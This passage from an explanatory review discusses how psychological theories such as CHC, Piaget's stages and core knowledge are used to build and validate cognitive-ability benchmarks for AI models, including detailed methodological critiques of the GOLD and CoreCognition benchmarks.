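To tell two skills apart, a benchmark needs tasks that depend on them to different degrees. MERA Multi's designers assign each of its 18 datasets to as many skills as the dataset needs, which is more accurate than assigning only one skill to a task that needs several. The benchmark's knowledge branch separates everyday knowledge from common domain knowledge, but the same three audio datasets count as tests of both. No set of scores on those datasets could show whether models differ in one kind of knowledge but not the other.

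### Broad frameworks for general AI

Since late 2025, several groups have used psychology to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its abilities. The paper bases its tests on CHC theory, and McGrew is a co-author. The framework has ten domains worth 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, scored 57%.

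*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes CHC theory from the choice of tests and weights used to apply it to AI. Psychologists developed the theory long before anyone wanted a verdict on AI, so nobody can have designed it to make models look good or bad. But the tests and weights were chosen for AI, so that choice could have been biased for or against the models.

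*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten domains chosen by Hendrycks and colleagues with a list of 16 broad abilities by McGrew. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six of the 16, including smell, touch and physical movement. They also have separate domains for storing and retrieving long-term memories, which McGrew's list combined into one ability. This split had good support, because CHC researchers have also separated the two since McGrew's list, as *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* explains.

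The split affects the result considerably. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, a deficit that Hendrycks and colleagues call perhaps the most significant bottleneck in current AI. Mo and colleagues started from the same theory but dropped memory from their list because they thought it less crucial for models than for people, so benchmark designers still have to decide whether to include an ability that the theory defines.

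The theory also doesn't determine how to combine the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, since a person with an extreme deficit in one usually has trouble functioning. GPT-5 gets 57% on an ordinary average but zero on a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, because it scores zero in one domain. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their total can mislead, and recommend reporting all ten scores.

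Google DeepMind published a different framework in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, draw on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science instead of a single theory. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition are two further faculties that combine the others. The two frameworks disagree about several abilities:

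| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | No domain of its own | A faculty |
| Planning | On-the-spot reasoning | Executive functions |
| Working out what others believe | On-the-spot reasoning | Nearest: social cognition |
| Producing images | Visual processing | Not yet included |
| Speed | A domain worth 10% | Measured separately, not a faculty |

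The disagreement about attention comes from the theories themselves. *How do we measure attention?* points out that CHC theory has no broad ability for attention and treats it as a property of several others, including fluid reasoning, working memory and processing speed. But many experimental psychologists study attention as a separate function. A benchmark designer who reports an "attention" score therefore takes a side in an open question, whether or not the benchmark's paper says so.

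Burnell and colleagues give short definitions for dozens of sub-abilities, which settle some cases that earlier benchmarks left unclear. They classify counting objects in a picture, for example, as high-level visual perception. They admit that the line between low-level and high-level perception is fuzzy, because it depends on how much the viewer has to interpret.

Their criterion for what counts as reasoning is harder to apply. They say the taxonomy covers what a system can do and not how it does it, but also that automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning. A correct answer to a matrix puzzle doesn't by itself show whether the model reasoned or matched a pattern. A benchmark designer would have to write puzzles that pattern matching is unlikely to solve, and explain why.

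Neither framework's categories have yet been shown to be distinct in models. Hendrycks and colleagues report scores for two models, which are too few for any useful correlation. Burnell and colleagues present profiles only of hypothetical systems. Burnell and Kelly (2026) launched a hackathon to build the tests for this second framework when they announced it in *Measuring progress toward AGI*.

### Do human categories fit machines?

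The argument against applying any of these theories to models is that they describe people. CHC factors summarise differences between people, which arise from genes, health and schooling. Models differ because of their size, training data and training methods, and there is no obvious reason why these causes should produce the same groups of abilities. For example, fluid reasoning and visual processing could be separate abilities in people but improve together in models, because developers who can afford more of one kind of training can usually afford more of the other.

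Some abilities have no clear counterpart between humans and AI. People see or touch written words, whereas a language model receives text directly as numbered fragments, so Burnell and colleagues had to add "text perception" to a list meant to describe human cognition. They also did not divide memory into short-term and long-term, because those mechanisms are specific to humans and may not be relevant to AI.

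A related danger is that people may assume a human explanation when they see a human label. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call this the "ascription fallacy". They examine Centaur, a language model that its developers trained on more than ten million choices from psychological experiments and presented as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Centaur predicts people's choices well. But in one standard experiment on learning from rewards, Da Pelo and colleagues found that other language models could come close to it without that training, just by looking up a description of the task. If different systems can match human behaviour about equally well, the match is weak evidence that any of them works like a human mind. By the same reasoning, a high score on tasks labelled "working memory" doesn't show that a model has anything like human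 working memory.

A benchmark can use human abilities as a target without claiming that models are organised the same way. An employer may want to know whether a system can remember instructions as well as a person, whatever mechanism it uses. The OECD took this approach in 2025, when it published scales for nine human abilities, including vision, language and social interaction, to show policymakers how close AI is to human performance. It has also argued that human abilities are a useful point of comparison because they stay relatively fixed while models change quickly.

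Using human categories only as a target is a good defence of the headings, but it supports narrower conclusions than people usually draw from the scores. A short test of visual processing is informative about a person because human scores on it correlate with many skills it leaves out, such as reading plans or packing a car. Those correlations may not hold for models, so a model with the same score may lack the other skills. Its score therefore covers only the tasks in the test and others very like them.

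The other reply to the objection is that a designer who wants to claim more than that has to check whether the theory fits models. Whether human categories apply to machines is partly an empirical question, which auditors can investigate with the methods described in earlier sections. They could test whether tasks for the same CHC ability agree across models after removing the overall level, whether models that pass Piaget's later tasks also pass the earlier ones, or whether models' counting errors show the limits found in infants. Ilić and Gignac found a poor fit in text benchmarks, which is a reason for caution but does not settle the question.

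A failed test would also be informative. If models routinely passed abstract problems but failed tasks that toddlers manage, a developer would learn that success on hard problems does not guarantee basic abilities. With a list that only names "perception" and "reasoning", there would be no reason to find that result surprising, because the list does not predict which abilities come first.

Which theory to use therefore depends on what the designer wants to say with the scores:

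| Purpose | Where to start | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Compare models with people across many abilities | CHC theory | Whether the broad abilities separate in models after allowing for a general factor |
| Find gaps in basic understanding of objects, number and space | Core knowledge | Whether results hold when the model has to predict or act as well as choose an answer |
| Test whether complex skills rest on simpler ones | Piaget's tasks, without treating the stages as abilities | Whether models that pass later tasks also pass earlier ones |
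| Balance the questions in a test of taught material | Bloom's revised taxonomy | Whether independent raters agree on the levels, and whether the model may have seen the answers |
| Study attention, planning or metacognition | Burnell and colleagues' faculties | Whether the new tests isolate each faculty |
| Survey many kinds of multimodal task | A merged list such as MERA Multi's | Whether readers will take the headings for separate abilities |

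## Sorting existing tasks under a theory

The easiest way for a designer to apply a chosen theory is to regroup existing questions under its headings. This requires no new images or questions, and for well-known benchmarks the scores of more than a hundred models are already available. *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021) linked 328 AI benchmarks to 14 abilities from cognitive science to find out which kinds of work AI research might affect. Whether model scores could distinguish the 14 abilities didn't matter much for that purpose, but it does matter when a designer reports a separate score for each ability.

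A careful regrouping has five steps:

1. Write a rule for each category that says which tasks belong in it and which similar ones don't.
2. Have at least two people assign every task independently, without seeing any model scores.
3. Measure how often they agree, allowing for chance, and rewrite or drop the categories they can't agree on.
4. Use the scores of one set of models to remove tasks that are redundant or fit their category badly.
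5. Compute the final statistics on a different set of models.

The main example for multimodal models is GOLD, a benchmark that Xiong and colleagues derived from Piaget's theory and revised in November 2025. They put most of their effort into step 4.

### Would other people sort the tasks the same way?

A memory category might include any task whose answer depends on a fact the image doesn't contain. This rule clearly includes naming a landmark and excludes counting apples. But a question about a supply-and-demand graph requires the model both to remember what the curves mean and to reason from them. Unless the rule specifies how to classify such mixed tasks, raters will each decide on their own.

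Simple percentage agreement makes the rules look better than they are, because raters sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters sort 85 tasks and agree on 68 of them, or 80%. If each rater puts 20% of the tasks under perception, 20% under memory and 60% under reasoning, they would agree by chance on 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.6² = 44%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or about 0.64. Computing agreement for each category also helps, since raters who nearly always agree about reasoning could still be close to guessing about memory.

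Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, wrote a rubric for each of 18 capabilities, with descriptions and example tasks for every level of demand. They used agreement between raters to decide which capabilities to keep, and retained 16.

Desai and colleagues also had to sort benchmarks by what they measure. They copied a short phrase from each benchmark's paper, then grouped similar phrases. For example, "safety discrimination capabilities" and "content safety dataset" both became "safety detection". Readers can check each decision against the original phrase, but the method keeps the designers' labels, which a theory is supposed to replace.

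Xiong and colleagues say they annotated GOLD's tasks manually, according to the processing each task demands. For example, they class reading text as perception, recalling landmarks as memory, and inference within a subject as reasoning. They don't report how many annotators there were or how often the annotators agreed. Some disagreement seems likely, since GOLD puts basic medical knowledge under memory but biology under reasoning, and a second team using the same theory could easily have put both under the same heading.

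### How GOLD was built

Xiong and colleagues derived three task categories from Piaget's stages: Perception from the sensorimotor stage, Memory from the preoperational stage, and Reasoning from the concrete and formal operational stages. They then collected 85 tasks from MME, MMBench, BLINK and MMMU (college-level exam questions with images) and assigned each to one category.

The algorithm then fits a partial least squares model with the three categories and removes every task with a VIF above 5 (too similar to other tasks) or a loading below 0.75 (too weakly related to its category). It refits the model to the remaining tasks and repeats the process until every task passes. Finally, it checks each category's internal consistency and computes HTMT for each pair of categories.

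As printed, the loop removes both tasks in a near-duplicate pair at once, because both have high VIFs. Removing only one would lower the other's VIF, so the other could stay. A designer who copies the method can fix this by removing one task at a time and refitting after each removal.

The loop also removes evidence against the theory. A task placed in the wrong category will tend to have a low loading, and so will tasks in a category that makes no sense, because they have little in common. In both cases the loop deletes the tasks and leaves the categories unchanged. Since it removed more than 70 of the 85 tasks, the good statistics for the rest are weak evidence that Piaget's theory can organise multimodal tasks in general. Reporting how many tasks each category lost, and why, would have been informative.

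The paper says that 12 tasks remain, but its results table has 11:

| Category | Tasks in the results table | Apparent source |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Colour, counting, reading text | MME |
| Memory | Artworks, landmarks | MME |
| Memory | Basic medical knowledge | MMMU |
| Reasoning | Biology, computer science, economics, electronics, mathematics | MMMU |

The correct number of tasks is almost certainly 11. The average squared loading in Reasoning is 0.719. Five tasks with loadings of that size give a composite reliability (a measure of consistency calculated from the loadings) of 0.927, the value the paper reports, while six would give about 0.94. The same calculation gives three tasks each for Perception and Memory, which brings the total to 11.

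The sources in the table are inferred from the task names and scores. The first five are MME task names, and the other six match MMMU subjects. Scores on those six are all multiples of one thirtieth, as they would be with 30 questions per subject. A misprint in the first version of the paper is also evidence for MME, which scores its tasks out of 200. One model has 147.5 for artworks, while all the other task scores are below 100. The revised version has 73.8, half as much.

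If this is right, no questions from BLINK or MMBench remain in GOLD. GOLD's Perception category therefore underrepresents the construct, in Messick's terms, because it has no questions about depth, spatial relations or comparing images, which BLINK or MMBench could have supplied.

### The headline results

GOLD passes the usual test for separate categories. Its highest HTMT is 0.86, between Memory and Perception, compared with about 1.08 for the original MMBench and 1.21 for BLINK. Its VIFs range from 1.12 to 2.75. However, one measure of the fitted model's error in reproducing the observed correlations was 0.087, slightly above the limit of 0.08.

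Xiong and colleagues also compare GOLD with seven other benchmarks on three diagnostic scores, where higher is better, and on correlation with human ratings.

| Measure | GOLD | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of categories: 1 / (2 × highest HTMT) | 0.579 | 0.605 (SEEDBenchV2) |
| Task contribution: average loading | 0.833 | 0.926 (QBench) |
| Independence of tasks: 1 / typical VIF | 0.557 | 0.618 (BLINK) |
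| Average of the three | 0.656 | 0.610 (MME) |
| Correlation with human ratings | 0.736 | 0.702 (MMMU) |

GOLD ranks second on both separation and independence, and fifth of eight on contribution. SEEDBenchV2, whose categories were chosen by intuition, separates them slightly better than GOLD does. GOLD leads only when the three scores are averaged, and there is no particular reason to weight them equally.

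The comparison is also uneven. The pruning loop guarantees that GOLD has no loading below 0.75 and no VIF above 5, so two of the three scores measure what the loop selected for. The other benchmarks were scored without this pruning. The separation score uses the worst pair of categories, which favours benchmarks with few categories because they have fewer pairs that could score badly. GOLD has three pairs, while MMBench's six categories make 15.

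### Theory or source?

The separation between Perception and Reasoning may have little to do with Piaget's theory, because the two categories come from different benchmarks. Perception comes from MME, whose questions are yes-or-no, and Reasoning comes from MMMU, whose questions are exam questions, mostly multiple-choice. A model trained heavily on exam questions could do well on all of Reasoning, and a model that tends to answer "yes" could do badly on all of Perception. Either effect would separate the two categories. Answer format has produced separate factors in earlier studies of vision-language models.

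Desai and colleagues found that the source of a task can matter more than its subject. In benchmarks that test for bias against particular groups, models' rankings agreed more within a benchmark than across benchmarks. If the tests measured gender bias and racial bias, two gender tests from different benchmarks should have agreed more than a gender test and a race test from the same benchmark. Those were text tasks, but a shared source could also make GOLD's tasks agree.

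GOLD's own statistics give some support to the idea that source matters. To see this, we can use Cronbach's alpha, the measure of internal consistency that the paper reports for each category. For k tasks whose average correlation is r,

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Memory has three tasks and an alpha of 0.702, which implies an average correlation of about 0.44 between its tasks. The average is about 0.58 for Perception, which has an alpha of 0.804, and about 0.65 for Reasoning, which has an alpha of 0.902. An HTMT of 0.86 between Memory and Perception means that Memory tasks correlate with Perception tasks at 0.86 × √(0.44 × 0.58), or about 0.43. The Memory tasks therefore correlate about as strongly with the Perception tasks (counting, colour and reading text) as they do with one another. The pair passes the HTMT test only because the Perception tasks correlate more strongly with one another.

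One Memory task fits poorly with the other two. Given the three alphas and the range of VIFs, the task with the lowest VIF, 1.12, must be in Memory. At that VIF, the other tasks predict only about 11% of its variation, so it correlates with each of the other two Memory tasks at 0.33 or less. For the three correlations to average 0.44, those two tasks must correlate with each other at about 0.67 or more. The low-VIF task's loading can still exceed 0.75 because the category total includes the task itself.

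Medical knowledge, the only Memory task from MMMU, probably fits that category least well. Across the ten models listed in the first version of the paper, landmarks and artworks correlate at 0.65, while medical knowledge correlates with landmarks at 0.48 and with artworks at 0.22. Its average correlation with the five Reasoning tasks is 0.66. But ten models are very few, and leaving out InternVL3-2B, the weakest on medical questions, removes most of the difference. The relabelling test that Desai and colleagues used to compare BBQ with reasoning benchmarks could settle whether medical knowledge belongs under Memory or Reasoning if it were run on all the models. The test can also support an existing label, as it did for OR-Bench, a benchmark of excessive refusals, where the original label fitted better than reasoning, knowledge or comprehension by at least 0.52 each time.

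A designer can reduce this problem by requiring at least two sources and two answer formats in every category. The original pool made this partly possible, because MME, MMBench and BLINK all have counting tasks. A designer could also easily test the theory against a taxonomy that groups tasks only by source, with headings such as "from MME" and "from MMMU". If these categories separate as well as Perception and Reasoning do, the theory has added nothing detectable in the scores.

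### Is "Memory" Piaget's idea?

A category of artworks, landmarks and medicine has no obvious connection with Piaget's preoperational stage. Storing facts does not set that stage apart, since infants and adults also remember things. Piaget's best-known tests for the stage, such as the row of counters, do not test memory.

The other two categories fit only a little better. Infants in the sensorimotor stage can't read, yet reading text is one of GOLD's three Perception tasks. Reasoning combines two stages that Piaget separated. Perception, memory and reasoning are everyday terms for mental abilities, so someone could have chosen the same categories without knowing Piaget's theory.

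CHC theory's term "acquired knowledge" describes the Memory tasks better than "memory" does, because no task in GOLD tests whether a model can recall something new it was shown earlier. But renaming the heading "knowledge" would make it even harder to explain why biology and economics are under other headings, since answering a college economics question requires knowing some economics.

The most distinctive claim in Piaget's theory is that stages come in a fixed order, and GOLD doesn't test this properly. Average scores fall from Perception to Reasoning. GPT-4o gets 92.5% on colour and 70.0% on mathematics. Xiong and colleagues conclude that models are well optimised for low-level vision and that abstract reasoning is a major bottleneck. But the Perception tasks are yes-or-no questions about simple images, while the Reasoning tasks are college exams. Harder perception questions and easier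 reasoning questions could have reversed the order. To test the claim, a designer would need tasks of known difficulty for people, and would have to check whether individual models ever pass a later stage while failing an earlier one.

### Testing on the models used for pruning

Xiong and colleagues evaluated GOLD with scores for 165 models from VLMEvalKit, a public toolkit that also supplied the scores for their audit of MMBench and BLINK. They don't mention holding out any models, so they probably used the same scores to choose the tasks and to judge the result. Only 11 of the 85 candidate tasks passed the thresholds. Some of these will have passed partly by luck, and their loadings would probably fall in a new sample.

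Setting some models aside for testing would have required no new data. A designer could prune with half of the 165 models and compute every reported figure on the other half, keeping all versions of a model in the same half. The designer could also prune with older models and test on newer ones, which is closer to how people will use the benchmark. The drop in loadings and the rise in HTMT between the pruning models and the test models would show how much the pruning had overfitted to the models it used.

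The comparison with random groupings suggested for MMBench would be useful here too. It would group the 85 tasks at random many times and run the pruning loop on each grouping. If the remaining tasks often reached an HTMT of 0.86 or less, GOLD's figure would be a product of the pruning. If they almost never did, that would be evidence for the categories, although the source of the tasks could still explain the figure.

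### Alpha and two kinds of category

Statisticians call measurement reflective if an ability produces the scores, and formative if the category is just a summary of its parts. The two are easy to confuse, but they require different evidence.

*The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies* (Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues, 2010) explains the difference for health questionnaires. Stress could be measured by asking about events such as job loss, divorce or a death in the family. These events add up to stress, but there is no reason for them to occur together, so the correlation between them isn't evidence about the questionnaire's quality. The 43 experts behind the checklist agreed that internal consistency, which is what alpha measures, is only meaningful for reflective measurement. Even then, all the items must measure one thing, which alpha can't establish.

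Xiong and colleagues say they adopt a formative model, but the equation they print is the reflective one, in which each task score equals a loading times the ability, plus error. They then cite alphas above 0.70 as evidence of reliability. If GOLD's categories are formative, these alphas and most of the HTMT result are irrelevant. If the categories are reflective, the alphas are relevant, but they have described their method incorrectly.

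To tell a reflective measure from a formative one, Mokkink and colleagues suggest asking whether all the scores would be expected to change if the construct changed. GOLD's Reasoning category looks reflective, because a model that became better at reasoning would be expected to improve in economics, electronics and mathematics. Its Memory category looks formative, as a total of several kinds of knowledge, because a developer could add medical textbooks to a model's training data without making the model any better at recognising landmarks.

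A formative category should be judged mainly by whether its parts cover what its name implies. Removing a part is risky because it changes what the total means. The usual statistics also differ. *An empirical study of augmented analytics adoption*, a business study, assesses a four-part construct using each part's weight in the total, whether that weight could be due to chance, and the variance inflation factor (VIF). GOLD's Memory category would need the same figures and an argument that artworks, landmarks and medicine are a fair sample of what models know.

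### What agreement with people shows

Xiong and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard for reliability and treat GOLD's correlation of 0.736 with it as a sign of better interpretability. MMMU's correlation is only slightly lower, at 0.702. Even if all 165 models had human ratings, a correlation of 0.70 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.77. The interval for the difference between the two correlations is narrower, since both come from the same models. If six of GOLD's 11 tasks are from MMMU, much of GOLD's agreement with human evaluation may also come from MMMU.

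The ratings may also have influenced which tasks were kept. If the model fitted to GOLD included Chatbot Arena scores, as the models fitted to MMBench and BLINK did, people's votes affected the loadings used to select tasks. They would also have affected the total score, which weights the categories by their tasks' contributions. These weights are not stable, since GPT-4o's total rose from 165.7 to 216.3 between the two versions of the paper, although its task scores are the same wherever both versions report them.

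People who vote for the better of two answers may prefer one because it is correct, clear, friendly or nicely formatted. They don't judge perception, memory and reasoning separately, so one overall preference score can't show that these three categories are distinct. Any benchmark that tracks the general quality of models will correlate with that score. A low correlation is equally hard to interpret. Xiong and colleagues suggest that BLINK may not reflect real-world reasoning because its correlation was 0.27. But BLINK was designed to test perception that is hard to put into words, which could be a real and useful ability even if it has little effect on votes in a chat.

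Developers who want to predict which model users will like can reasonably compare benchmark scores with human preferences. To check whether a benchmark measures a particular cognitive ability, it is better to compare its scores with those from another test of the same ability. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends checking that two independently built benchmarks for one ability correlate strongly, an idea that goes back to Cronbach and Meehl.

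Researchers should state the expected direction and size of each correlation in advance, as Mokkink and colleagues advise, for instance that a measure will correlate at least 0.10 higher with one test than with another. For GOLD, one could predict that Perception will correlate more with an independent counting test than with a test of art history, and that Memory will correlate more with the art history test. Mokkink and colleagues also warn against calling a popular comparison test a gold standard. In their field, they accept the term only for the full version of a test when a shortened version is compared with it.

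### Old questions and newer models

Regrouped tasks also keep their original difficulty. In the revised paper, Xiong and colleagues admit that GOLD may be too simple for the latest models, many of which are nearly perfect on several tasks. In the first version, six of the ten models already scored exactly 96.3% on reading text. A task on which most good models tie can't help rank them, and its scores can't correlate much with other measures. Mokkink and colleagues note that a large ceiling effect may mean that a test leaves out part of its construct, which here would be harder text.

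The Reasoning tasks leave more room for improvement but measure it coarsely, because each subject has only 30 questions. One question is worth 3.3 points, and a model with a true accuracy of 70% would typically score about 8 points too high or too low by chance. GPT-4o's lead over InternVL3-78B in mathematics, 70.0% to 66.7%, is a difference of one question.

Xiong and colleagues also started from the premise that abstract reasoning is largely out of reach for these models, which is no longer true of the best models in 2026. GOLD puts concrete and abstract reasoning in one category, which did not matter much when models could do little abstract reasoning. A designer who takes Piaget seriously would now want to score the two separately, which would mean going back to the pool for tasks that the loop may have deleted.

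Regrouping existing tasks is still worth trying before writing new questions, especially to find out which parts of a theory have no tasks. Designers can use the categories before they have passed the checks above, as long as the benchmark's documentation states that they are not yet validated. *S1CogBench* (2026) sorts 24 tasks from published experiments and benchmarks into ten domains, and the caption of its task list reads, "Domains organize the tasks and are not validated latent factors."

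## Writing new questions from a defined ability

A designer who regroups old questions can only use what other people have already asked, which is why GOLD has no questions about depth or spatial relations. Writing new questions takes far more work, but the designer can start from an ability and choose what else each question requires of a model.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind SEED-Bench, used this approach in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*. Their benchmark, CoreCognition, has 1,503 questions on 12 abilities, which they arrange by Piaget's stages. Five abilities are sensorimotor, four are concrete operational and three are formal operational. They assign none to the preoperational stage because they regard it as a transition. GOLD's designers, however, derived their whole Memory category from that stage.

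### From a definition to a finished question

Object permanence is the understanding that objects continue to exist when nobody can perceive them. This definition is short, which makes the process of writing new questions from it easy to follow.

The next step is to write a prototype, a general situation in which the ability should matter. Li and colleagues took one from experiments with infants, in which someone hides a ball under one of several cups and then moves the cups. They wrote 5 to 10 prototypes for each ability. Annotators turned these into concrete items, using their own recordings, simulations, AI-generated images and material from the internet. A finished item might be a video of a yellow ball and three cups, with the question "Which cup is the ball under?" and the options left, middle and right.

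Every item had to follow three rules:

1. A model that lacks the ability should get the question wrong.
2. The question should demand as little as possible besides the ability, and should not overlap with the other 11.
3. Nobody should be able to work out the answer from the text alone.

The cup question does well on the third rule if the ball ends up in each position equally often, but it does worse on the other two. A model that guesses will be right a third of the time. The question also presupposes that the ball exists, so the hard part is following the right cup. An adult who loses track during a fast shuffle can get it wrong without suspecting that the ball has vanished. The question also overlaps somewhat with spatiality, another of the 12 abilities, which Li and colleagues illustrate with a child who watches someone move an object from one cup to another.

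Control items can separate these demands by changing one or two features of the original video. Li and colleagues made something similar for only 45 of their questions, but a designer could make a set like this for every prototype:

| Version | Right answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque cups, shuffled (the original) | The cup with the ball | Any of the problems below |
| Opaque cups that stay still | The cup with the ball | Trouble with hidden objects, if the model passes the next version |
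| Transparent cups, shuffled | The cup with the ball | Poor tracking, or a misread question |
| Someone takes the ball away before the shuffle, and "none" is an option | None | A habit of always naming a cup |
| No video, only the question | Impossible to know | Nothing, but accuracy well above a third means that something in the text gives the answer away |

Making so many versions by hand is slow. Several of the same researchers later automated the work for models that generate video. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, wrote 150 small programs for the animation software Blender, each of which produced 10,000 clips. Some of the programs' settings, such as the number of containers or how often they swap places, change the problem itself, while others, such as colour and lighting, change only its appearance. In one program, two marked boxes close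 over different objects, trade places and open again, so a model that goes by position alone will put the wrong object in each box.

The model is given the first half of a clip and must generate the second half. This avoids the presupposition in the cup question, because the model can generate an empty box. But someone has to judge the videos. Twenty people compared them in pairs, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues turned their choices into ratings like those of chess players. These ratings rank the models but don't measure how often even the best one loses a hidden object.

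The last step is a human check. In CoreCognition, annotators from separate groups reviewed each question in two rounds and discarded any that broke the rules. Another 20 people, hired online, then answered questions, and Li and colleagues rechecked any that people consistently got wrong. This is a good way to find faulty questions, but it can't show that a question measures the intended ability, since most people would pass the cup question just by watching carefully.

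### How models did on CoreCognition

Li and colleagues tested 230 models with 11 different prompts. (The number is 219 in an appendix, after they removed models whose replies often matched none of the options.) In the paper's results table, people averaged 87.0% and the best model, OpenAI's o1, averaged 74.9%. The gap given in the paper's text is larger and would put people at about 91%.

| Stage | Ability | People | o1 | GPT-4o |
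|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | Boundary (where one object ends) | 85.7 | 78.8 | 87.2 |
| Sensorimotor | Continuity | 78.9 | 64.0 | 63.4 |
| Sensorimotor | Permanence | 88.1 | 57.0 | 52.9 |
| Sensorimotor | Spatiality | 75.6 | 61.2 | 68.0 |
| Sensorimotor | Perceptual constancy | 90.7 | 87.8 | 81.2 |
| Concrete operational | Intuitive physics | 91.5 | 75.5 | 58.8 |
| Concrete operational | Perspective-taking | 92.0 | 55.2 | 43.1 |
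| Concrete operational | Conservation | 88.9 | 78.4 | 70.0 |
| Concrete operational | Hierarchical relations | 71.9 | 75.5 | 57.5 |
| Formal operational | Understanding intentions | 82.0 | 87.5 | 85.2 |
| Formal operational | Mechanical reasoning | 87.7 | 85.1 | 77.5 |
| Formal operational | Tool use | 91.9 | 98.2 | 96.9 |

The main finding is that models do better on abilities that children develop late than on those they develop early. A simple average of o1's scores is 70% for the first stage, 71% for the second and 90% for the third. But scores don't rise steadily from stage to stage. GPT-4o does worst on the middle stage, with averages of 71%, 57% and 87%.

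The finding also depends heavily on which abilities count as late. Li and colleagues illustrate intentions with the example of seeing someone reach for a cup and realising that they want to drink. They argue that this ability fully matures at around 12, so they place it in the last stage. But a toddler can make this inference, and core knowledge theory includes agents and their goals among the earliest systems. Children also use tools such as spoons long before 11. If intentions and tool use moved to an earlier stage, mechanical reasoning would be the only late ability left, and the contrast would be much weaker.

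The results also don't show that models fail at things infants can do, because Li and colleagues deliberately made the questions harder than the original experiments. Adults got only 76% right on spatiality. The large deficits on particular abilities are harder to dismiss. o1 scored 31 points below people on permanence and 37 points below them on perspective-taking.

Comparing abilities is harder when their questions have different numbers of options. Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy expected from guessing, which isn't a good correction. A perfect model would score 2 on true-or-false questions and 4 on questions with four options. It is better to use

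(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score, whatever the format. The choice probably matters little here, because the uncorrected scores show a similar trend.

Most changes to the prompt didn't help, but describing the concept under test raised average accuracy by more than 6%. Li and colleagues suggest that the description helps a model retrieve knowledge it already has. It may also just make an unclear question clearer. Either way, models got some questions wrong that they could answer with the description, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean that a model lacks the ability.

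Larger models were not much better at most of the early abilities. For all but two of the nine abilities in the first two stages (perceptual constancy and hierarchical relations), accuracy rose significantly less with size than it did for the abilities in the last stage, and for perspective-taking it fell. Li and colleagues conclude that scaling alone will not supply core knowledge. But better training data could improve a model without making it larger.

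Newer models have replaced all of those in the table, so its scores are mainly useful for showing a pattern to look for in their successors. *KidVis* (2026), a benchmark of six basic visual abilities, has somewhat newer results. Children aged six and seven averaged 95.3%, GPT-4o 40.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.5% and GPT-5 67.3%. GPT-5 was still far behind the children, but its gap was about half of GPT-4o's. This shows that basic visual abilities can improve quickly, but it doesn't refute the finding about size, since OpenAI may have improved GPT-5 in other ways.

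### Weak links between stages, strong links to benchmarks

Li and colleagues found that many correlations between abilities were below 0.4. Permanence, spatiality and continuity, which are early abilities, were only weakly related to most later ones, whereas several later abilities correlated well with one another. If later abilities build on earlier ones, one might expect a model that is good at the early ones to be good at the later ones too. Li and colleagues conclude that models lack the "developmental scaffolding" found in people.

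A second set of correlations in the same paper seems to support the opposite conclusion. Models' scores on all but two of the 12 abilities, perspective-taking and intuitive physics, strongly predicted their scores on 26 public benchmarks and on nine higher-level abilities from SEED-Bench. Li and colleagues present this as evidence that core knowledge is essential for higher-level reasoning.

Both results can be true. Suppose two abilities each correlate with a benchmark at 0.7. The lowest possible correlation between the two abilities is then

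0.7 × 0.7 − (1 − 0.7²) = −0.02

so they could be completely unrelated. A benchmark that mixes many kinds of question can be related to each of several abilities even if those abilities have nothing to do with one another.

The two interpretations are harder to reconcile. If a strong correlation shows that benchmark performance depends on core abilities, then a weak one should show that mechanical reasoning does not depend on permanence, which makes it hard to call permanence essential. If correlations are poor evidence of dependence, neither conclusion follows.

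Weak correlations between abilities are probably poor evidence against a fixed order. Among adults, object permanence and mechanical reasoning would hardly correlate either, because almost every adult understands that hidden objects still exist. If one ability is a prerequisite for another, nobody should have the later one without the earlier one. o1 seems to be an exception, with 57% on permanence and 98% on tool use. But knowledge of what tools are for is often enough to choose the right one, with no hidden object involved, so these scores are also weak evidence against a fixed order.

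The strong links between permanence and benchmark scores may just reflect a general factor, since better models tend to do better at most things. An auditor could control for each model's overall performance and check whether permanence still predicts benchmark scores. A more direct test is to train a model on permanence and see whether its other abilities improve. Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained a video generator on 1.5 million clips about hidden and solid objects, and it then ranked third of 14 models. However, the test clips came from the same 150 programs as the training clips, so the trained model would have to be tested on something different to show whether permanence supports other abilities.

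### Pairs of pictures that reverse the answer

CoreCognition's most useful idea for other designers is its use of 45 control questions. Each one pairs an original question with the same question about an altered picture, for which the opposite answer is correct. One original tests perceptual constancy with a picture of a bridge stretching out to sea. The bridge looks narrower in the distance, but the correct answer is that its width stays the same. In the altered picture, the bridge actually narrows.

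| Original | Altered | Published interpretation | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Core knowledge | Two lucky guesses |
| Right | Wrong | Shortcut: the model repeats what is usually true of such pictures | The model understands perspective but can't see the alteration |
| Wrong | Right | Core deficit: right for the wrong reason | The model favours one answer |
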